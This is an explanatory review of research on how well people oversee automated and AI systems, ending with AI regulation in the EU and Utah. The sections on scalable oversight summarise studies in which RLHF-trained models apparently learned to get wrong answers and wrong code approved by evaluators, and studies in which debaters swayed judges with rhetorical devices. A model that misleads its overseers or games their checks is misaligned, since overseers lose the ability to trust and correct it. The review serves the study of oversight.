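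Knowing about a fault also doesn't protect people who fail to act on it. In 2018, a Tesla using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the driver was a software engineer who had noticed the car steering toward that barrier before. He still relied on Autopilot there. He had not built the system, but he knew where it was likely to fail, which is more useful than knowing how such systems work in general. His case does not show how often this happens, since drivers who notice a fault and take over in time rarely appear in accident reports.

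## Can training, accountability or practice make people better overseers?

Training can make people better at catching a system's errors, but in experiments it has usually helped with one kind of error and not another. Holding people accountable for accuracy helped students but made no significant difference to pilots. Practice seems to help mainly when people find out about the system's errors, and long use of a system may weaken the skills they need to check it.

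### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared people who had only heard that an aid could fail with people who had seen it fail. The participants were 23 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

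The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

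When the aid first missed a fault, 80 percent of the students who had only heard about failures missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms. The groups were small, and these figures probably represent eight of ten students and two of eleven. But the experience did not help when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. In that case, 74 percent of all the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups.

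In a companion experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some students saw an automated aid make wrong diagnoses during training. They later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard about failures, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues consider this narrow effect desirable because it shows that people can trust one function of a system more than another. The students who experienced missed alarms had seen only correct diagnoses in training, so they had no new reason to doubt the diagnoses. But because the effect is narrow, trainers have to know in advance which kinds of failure to demonstrate.

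By the second missed alarm, the students who had only heard about failures had caught up, with just 22 percent missing the fault. They had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others learned in training. The benefit of training may therefore be that the first failure happens where it can't hurt anyone. But the second missed alarm came soon after the first, so the experiment does not show how long the lesson lasts. In the complacency experiments of the 1990s, people kept missing the failures of a consistently reliable system even after a catastrophic failure.

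Skitka's lesson on automation bias had the opposite effect to experiencing missed alarms.

| Training | Effect when the aid flagged nothing | Effect when the aid gave wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson on automation bias (Skitka) | No fewer missed events | Fewer wrong instructions followed |
| Experience of missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | Fewer missed faults, at first | No difference |
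| Experience of wrong diagnoses (companion experiment) | No extra monitoring | More thorough checking |

One possible reason is that people can apply a lesson about checking advice whenever advice appears, but to catch a missing alarm they have to keep looking without a prompt.

Even thorough checking doesn't always help. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that such people either discount the contrary evidence or look at it without taking it in. Training them to check more would not solve either problem.

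### Warnings about error

A warning is much easier to give than a training session. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings with another version of the invented Lyndsay syndrome. Participants diagnosed it by judging which of two cell colours was more common in a tissue sample. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with one particular 60:40 mix of colours.

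In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80 percent were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. On the ten samples where the AI was wrong, students told the error rate made errors 13 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those told the accuracy rate and 29 percent for those told nothing. Vicente and Matute conclude that people should be told the risk of error instead of the accuracy, but the difference between 13 and 20 percent was not statistically significant. The experiment provides stronger evidence that stating an error rate is better than saying nothing.

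The warning did not work by correcting an overestimate of the AI's accuracy. The students who had read nothing about its accuracy later gave the best estimate of its error rate (22 percent, when the true rate was 17 percent), yet they followed its errors most often.

Among 198 people recruited online, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors on the samples the AI got wrong, from about 30 percent to 17 percent. The warning did not increase errors on the other samples, but most of these were so easy that people hardly needed the AI. On a harder task, the same warning might lead people to reject corrections they need. In a third experiment, people who had read the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

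### Physicians with AI training

A longer course did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and inserted serious errors into three of the six for the other half.

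Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with an uncertainty range of about 7 to 21. Since half of the cases contained errors, the drop in score on those cases was probably about twice as large.

Not all of this loss is automation bias, because the comparison group had good advice on the three altered cases. A physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have missed whatever the good advice would have added. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the loss came from following wrong advice.

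As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians, so it also can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of whether access to a language model improves diagnosis, has the same limitation, since all 60 of its physicians had AI training. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it at random and then give both groups some wrong advice.

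### Accountable for what?

Accountability can reduce errors, depending on what people are accountable for. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students accountable for different aspects of a simulated flight. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those accountable for other things, such as responding quickly or keeping the target centred, did not. This makes sense, because being accountable for speed gives students a reason to skip checks.

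*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students who searched for targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Only students who were not held accountable made more errors with the less reliable aid.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect, although pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors. Pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter's reminder may add little. In the personnel selection study from the first section, people checked more thoroughly when told about the system's errors, but not when told about their responsibility.

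Accountability can also encourage deference. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study, for example, would follow up even doubtful findings for legal reasons. A doctor who has to justify overruling a system, but not agreeing with it, has an incentive to agree. Sánchez cites Sokol's recommendation that clinicians record their reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it, which would remove this imbalance. Under this recommendation, the fact that the system gave the advice does not count as a reason.

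### Army and Navy air-defence crews

An organisation's rules and training may matter as much as the people in it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares US Army crews who operate the Patriot missile system with US Navy crews who operate Aegis, a similar system on ships. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and try to identify them. Both can also fire without a human command unless a person stops them.

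Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice fired on allied aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three people. In at least one case, the attack required a human operator's approval, and the operator gave it.

The Navy gives people a larger role. Several sailors help identify each radar contact, and a training manual warns them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may malfunction. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

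These cases show that trained professionals with similar equipment can make opposite errors. Patriot operators accepted incorrect output, while the Vincennes crew failed to use correct output. Doctrine and training plausibly contributed, but a handful of disasters in two organisations is too little evidence to establish that they did. The Army and Navy faced different threats, and the incidents were 15 years apart. Nobody knows how often either service's crews correctly accepted or overruled their systems, so the cases don't show which approach works better.

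The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so its warnings may be a response to the disaster and are weak evidence of how the Vincennes crew had learned to treat Aegis. The same manual tells crews to assume a contact is an enemy if it does not identify itself correctly and time is short. Distrust of the equipment therefore doesn't necessarily make a crew slower to fire.

A stronger test would assign crews at random to one doctrine or the other and give them the same faults in a simulator.

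### Practice with and without feedback

Professionals who use automation usually get little feedback about its errors. A radiologist who accepts a wrong automated reading may never learn what happened to the patient. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The lack of feedback may be one reason.

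Practice without feedback can make people worse overseers. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong recommendations more often in the second half of the assisted task than in the first. Those who had read about its errors showed no such increase.

The students who experienced missed alarms in Bahner's experiment also heard from the experimenter how well they had detected faults. This feedback may have been essential, because someone who doesn't notice a missed alarm can't learn from it. The experiment does not separate the effect of the failures from the effect of the feedback.

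Manzey and colleagues found that an automated aid's failures affect people's later behaviour more strongly than its successes do. Training may therefore need to show people only a few well-chosen failures, but the same tendency could lead them to give up on a good system after one conspicuous error.

Feedback also has to show people whether their judgment was right. The physicians who treated Lyndsay syndrome learned immediately whether each patient had recovered, but not whether that patient would have recovered without the drug. The most useful feedback for an overseer would show whether the person or the system was right each time they disagreed, along with some cases where they agreed and were both wrong.

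A good system makes too few errors to give its overseers much practice at catching them. If a program is wrong on one scan in 200 and a radiologist reads 50 scans a day, the radiologist sees an error about once every four days, and may not find out about it for months. Trainers can plant errors to provide more practice, but a radiologist trained on a program that is wrong 30 percent of the time may then be too suspicious of one that is almost always right.

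### Can using a system erode the skill to oversee it?

Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced an automated system is, the more crucial the human contribution may become, because people must step in when the system cannot cope. But skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at operating the system manually. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors will not have had the chance to learn.

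The best-known evidence from medical AI comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four endoscopy centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, and compared the three months before the system's introduction with the three months after.

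According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent afterwards (145 of 648). The margin of error for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than AI could still have caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when they did another 734 colonoscopies with AI, for a total of 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas.

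The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it three months earlier. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, similar systems raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If AI helped in Poland too, either the doctors' skills had declined too quickly for it to compensate, or something else had reduced detection both with and without AI. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

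Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the system's marks and searched less carefully when it was off. A change of habit might be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Sánchez searched in August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. He may have missed some, because he selected the studies alone and did not aim to be exhaustive.

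Laboratory experiments provide some indirect evidence that practice helps. Manzey and colleagues compared three aids for supervising a simulated system and found that people who had used the most automated aid had difficulty when they had to work manually again. The airline pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had kept their manual flying skills but had trouble navigating without a map display, so some skills may fade faster than others.

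Vicente and Matute found a different kind of harm when they disconnected the AI after the assisted task and asked participants to classify more samples alone. In the second experiment, participants who had not been warned misclassified about 27 percent of the kind of sample that the AI had got wrong, compared with about 14 percent for those who had been warned. They seem to have learned the AI's mistake. This is a serious problem for overseers, because they would then fail on the same cases as the system. The test came immediately after the assisted task, so it does not show how long the effect lasts.

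Regular work without AI might preserve doctors' skills, but it could harm patients. If AI raises adenoma detection by 9 to 14 percentage points, a clinic that did one colonoscopy in ten without it would miss adenomas in about one more patient per hundred. Doctors could avoid this harm by practising on recorded examinations. Where the task allows, they could also commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, so that they practise on real cases and still get the system's help.

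## Can someone oversee a system that is better at the task?

People can catch some of the errors made by an AI system that is better than they are at a task, but they often overrule so many of its right answers that they would do better to accept all of its answers. They do best when they can check the system's evidence themselves.

In most of the experiments so far, a good specialist could match the system or see what was wrong with its advice. A neuroradiologist, for example, can recognise a harmless loop in a blood vessel that a program has flagged as an aneurysm. If a system is better than every specialist, its errors may look just like correct answers that the specialists don't understand.

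### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

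| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than alone, but when the AI was better at the task than they were, they usually made its results worse. One group of researchers found both patterns with AI systems that were each 73 percent accurate. People identifying birds were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73 percent.

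Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Some of the losses may have a simpler explanation. People tend to give their own judgement some weight however good it is, and this does more harm when their judgement is poor. But that can't explain the gain on the bird task, where people must have had some idea of which cases to leave to the AI.

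The type of participant made no significant difference to the results. Expertise may still help, because much of its benefit would come from making people better than the AI in the first place. The results also varied widely between experiments, so a weaker person does not always make a stronger system worse. The quiz players in Gor's tournaments were less accurate than a typical AI teammate but ended up well ahead of it, although they had two AI answers to choose from.

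A weaker judge's opinion can also be useful if someone else decides how much it counts. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from medical professionals and AI systems was more accurate than using either alone, because the two made different errors. When diagnoses are combined this way, doctors contribute what they know without having to judge when to overrule the AI.

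### Non-experts questioning a stronger model

"Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way to study it, known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers use expert answers to grade the results.

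*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind. Some participants answered exam questions on specialised subjects. Others answered a question about a story of about 5,000 words in five minutes, which was too little time to read it. Both groups could question a chatbot.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
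|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best method tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model were more accurate than either the model alone or people working unaided, but each column is based on only four people. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who had outperformed the model alone. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which someone overseeing a superhuman system could not. They were overconfident too, since when the group's combined confidence in an exam answer reached the maximum of 99 percent, the answer was right only 81 percent of the time.

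*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data and found that people did worse on exam questions when they had longer conversations with the model. It suggests that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because people probably also had longer conversations about harder questions. The strategy works only while people know things that the model does not, which becomes rarer as models improve.

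In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually right, but not that its initial answer was right for exactly three of their four questions. They were 55 percent accurate alone and 71 percent after questioning the model. If they had accepted its initial answer every time, they would have scored 75 percent.

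The participants' scepticism both helped and hurt their accuracy. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model initially got wrong, but they also got about 100 of the other 576 wrong. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had found contradictions in what it told them or pieced together the answer from its replies, so they worked out the right answer themselves for about a fifth of the 192 questions.

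Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. In a second experiment, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

A person who accepts every answer scores well only if the system is usually honest and competent, and will keep accepting its answers if it starts to fail or deceive. Catching such a system may be worth losing a few points of accuracy, but only if people can recognise its wrong answers.

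### Judging a debate between AI systems

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped that false claims would be easier to expose than to defend, so that the person could follow the argument even if they couldn't find the answer alone.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The AI debaters could read and quote the stories, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent after questioning a single AI adviser, and 88 percent after a debate. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

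These judges were non-experts only in that they had not seen the story. They could understand the decisive passage as soon as a debater quoted it, whereas a layperson judging a debate about heart surgery might not understand the evidence.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). They recruited 507 people for several experiments and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while questioning a single adviser changed it from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

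Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps human judges and a single adviser doesn't, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate group, so their final accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points, and they may have done no better than guessing. The debate group also started with more wrong answers to correct than the adviser group. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which is within the margin of error of about 15.

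The judges' confidence somewhat predicted their accuracy. Among those who had read a debate on the question, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the whole group. An organisation could therefore use only the confident verdicts, though about a quarter of them would still be wrong.

Debaters can also win with rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a device such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least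 one AI judge, so the average effect of such devices may be smaller, but training a system to win debates would also select for devices that work.

Judges in this experiment were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the difference may come from the stories, since there were only four and the order was fixed for each. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. This gap may also depend partly on the story, but it fits Khan's result, where judges had genuine quotations to rely on.

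Oversight probably becomes harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

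### Answers trained to win approval

Developers often train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, a model can earn high ratings by being convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people approved a model's wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training used automatic scores in place of human ratings. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer about a story, with the text in front of them. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests.

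| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. Beforehand, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all of the evaluator's tests, and the code was harder to read. Expertise is of limited use to reviewers who have too little time to apply it, and these evaluators, who had the skills for the tasks, could probably have found many more errors with more time.

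Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the original study's training. The program that scored answers about a story never saw the story. The model being trained saw so little of it that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model in one of the three settings, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and higher scores now came with higher accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

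The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, but better evidence of how people respond to persuasive wrong answers, however a model came to write them. A similar flaw in training could arise with a superhuman system. A person who can't follow an answer, like a scoring program without access to the story, can reward only what sounds right.

### How reliable are expert answers?

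The tasks in all of these experiments had known right answers. In some professional work, the only standard is expert judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how reliable that standard is when experienced researchers judge proposals for AI safety research.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, when chance would give about 50. After discussion, the preferences researchers were highly confident in matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68 percent of the time.

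For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers agreed with these preferences 77 percent of the time. A stricter method, which used only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83 percent. The best AI model agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time.

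The 77 percent measures agreement, not accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that researchers are equally accurate and make errors independently. If each picks the better proposal with probability p, two of them agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77 percent then implies each researcher is right about 87 percent of the time, and agreement of 53 percent implies about 62 percent. Even a perfect system would match only about 87 percent of the preferences in the final test, and the test would count its other choices as errors. The test could not distinguish this system from one that made real mistakes on the same pairs.

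Experts can also agree because they share the same mistakes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests predicted the results of 50 of them. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of something, such as a web page, to different users and compares the results. The practitioners' predictions were right 48.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. The majority was right in 24 of the 50 cases, and high-confidence predictions did no better. These practitioners could have recognised a superhuman forecaster by running the tests and counting how often it was right, but not by comparing its predictions with their own.

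### Work that a computer can check

People can oversee a stronger system more easily when they can measure its results. Anthropic reports that AI agents found a way to make a language model less deceptive, and that it worked better than ideas from experienced researchers. People could use safety tests to compare the ideas' effects, so nobody had to decide which idea sounded best.

Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The check works equally well if the proof's author is dishonest or far more capable than any mathematician. Such checks are becoming more useful as people apply AI systems to more ambitious mathematics. Liu and colleagues, for example, mention that OpenAI has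 reported a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids.

A person still has to judge whether the theorem in Lean is the one they wanted proved. Suppose someone asks an AI system to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number, the proof is trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The kernel would accept this proof. A mathematician could find the mistake by reading the definition, without following the proof. They should also check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, which Lean can list.

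Reading a theorem's statement is usually much less work than checking its proof, which may run to hundreds of pages. But reading the statement still takes domain expertise, especially in advanced fields where one statement can depend on many definitions.

Ordinary software tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases that someone thought to try. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A proof can cover every possible input, but only if someone has stated precisely what the program should do. For many professional judgements, such as whether a research proposal is promising, nobody knows how to write such a statement.

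## Whom do laws treat as qualified to oversee AI, and could qualification be tested?

The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be competent, but it doesn't define competence or require a test of it. A pilot programme in Utah relies on medical licences instead. Employers could test overseers more directly by planting errors in a system's output, much as airports test baggage screeners, but this would only cover the kinds of error the employer had anticipated.

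### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets oversight rules for high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 mainly requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

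Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them in the role. According to the Act's preamble, competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy.

Neither article names a profession or sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer should catch. However, Article 15 of the Act requires providers to state each system's accuracy in its instructions. A company that buys a hiring program will therefore learn how accurate it is, but need not find out how often its own staff notice the program's mistakes.

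One pass mark could hardly suit both exam grading and border control. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defends similar vagueness in its definition of effective oversight, because some settings demand more knowledge and control than others. Regulators could still set pass marks for particular uses. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak test of qualification, since the students in Skitka's study missed just as many unannounced events after a lesson about it.

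The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where such systems are especially useful.

A second person helps only if they don't make all the same mistakes as the first. If two officers would each wrongly confirm 50 of 100 false matches, about 25 will get past both when their errors are independent, but all 50 will when the same lookalikes fool them both.

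*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people could find a person in lists of similar faces selected by a passport-screening system. Participants made errors more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better than both groups. The study is one of the few that directly compare professionals and laypeople checking the same system's output. It suggests that a job title and daily practice are poor evidence of the "necessary competence", while some kinds of specialist training, or the selection of people for it, make a large difference.

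### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU postponed the oversight rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit and biometric identification, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. As of December 2026, the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 therefore don't yet bind anyone.

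The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, the duty to promote AI literacy, which already applies and covers more than high-risk systems. The original wording, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Under the amended article, they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

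Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that organisations need no certificates, standard courses or AI officer to comply. It still advises them to keep records of their training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it causes harm.

The weaker duty may make little difference to how well people judge AI output, because general AI literacy seems to help little. The German guidance also suggests role-specific training after the basics. That training may be more useful, but the guidance is not binding.

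### Oversight by medical licence in Utah

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Practising medicine normally requires a state licence, as KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports, so the company needed a temporary exemption from some state rules. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces with an app. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

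Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. The patient numbers come from the company's announcement, as described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
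| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or referral |

To reach the next stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing.

Licensed physicians have medical training and a reason to be careful, since they could lose their licences, but they may not know how this system fails. Under the office's description of the pilot, the physicians must be licensed in Utah but need not be dermatologists, and the description includes no test of whether they catch the system's errors. The signed contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), does require "technical expertise", but of the company as a whole.

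The 95 percent target tests the AI only if the physicians check its choices carefully. A physician who approved everything without reading it would produce 100 percent agreement and help the pilot advance. The agreement rate would be more informative if physicians chose a treatment from the photographs before seeing the AI's choice.

The early stages are also too small to rule out uncommon harms. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. The monthly samples in the third stage could miss rare errors. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were wrong, a random 10 percent sample would include none of the five about 59 percent of the time. Even when the sample includes an error, the physician still has to notice it.

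These gaps matter less for acne creams than they would for heart drugs. The state also requires severe adverse events to be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and any such event returns the system to full physician review.

Utah's authorities have disagreed about who should judge such systems. An earlier pilot by the company Doctronic lets AI renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board considered itself best placed to assess whether a renewal meets the standard of care. The AI office found that the platform was operating safely and declined to suspend the pilot, citing physician oversight and regular performance reports. The board's members know medicine, but one physician's impression of a few cases can't replace performance data, so the dispute was partly about which kind of knowledge qualifies someone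 to oversee AI.

### Pilots qualify on one aircraft at a time

To fly a large airliner, pilots need both a general licence and a type rating for that kind of aircraft, such as the Airbus A320. To earn the rating, they study the aircraft's systems, including the automation, and pass a practical test, usually in a simulator. They then take further checks, commonly every six months. Examiners apply numerical limits, such as staying within 100 feet of an assigned altitude in many manoeuvres. Pilots who fail must retrain and pass before they carry passengers again.

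Applied to medicine, this approach would start with a licence to practise. A radiologist would then qualify on one AI program at a time and be retested periodically. Retesting would also help detect skills that fade while the automation does the work.

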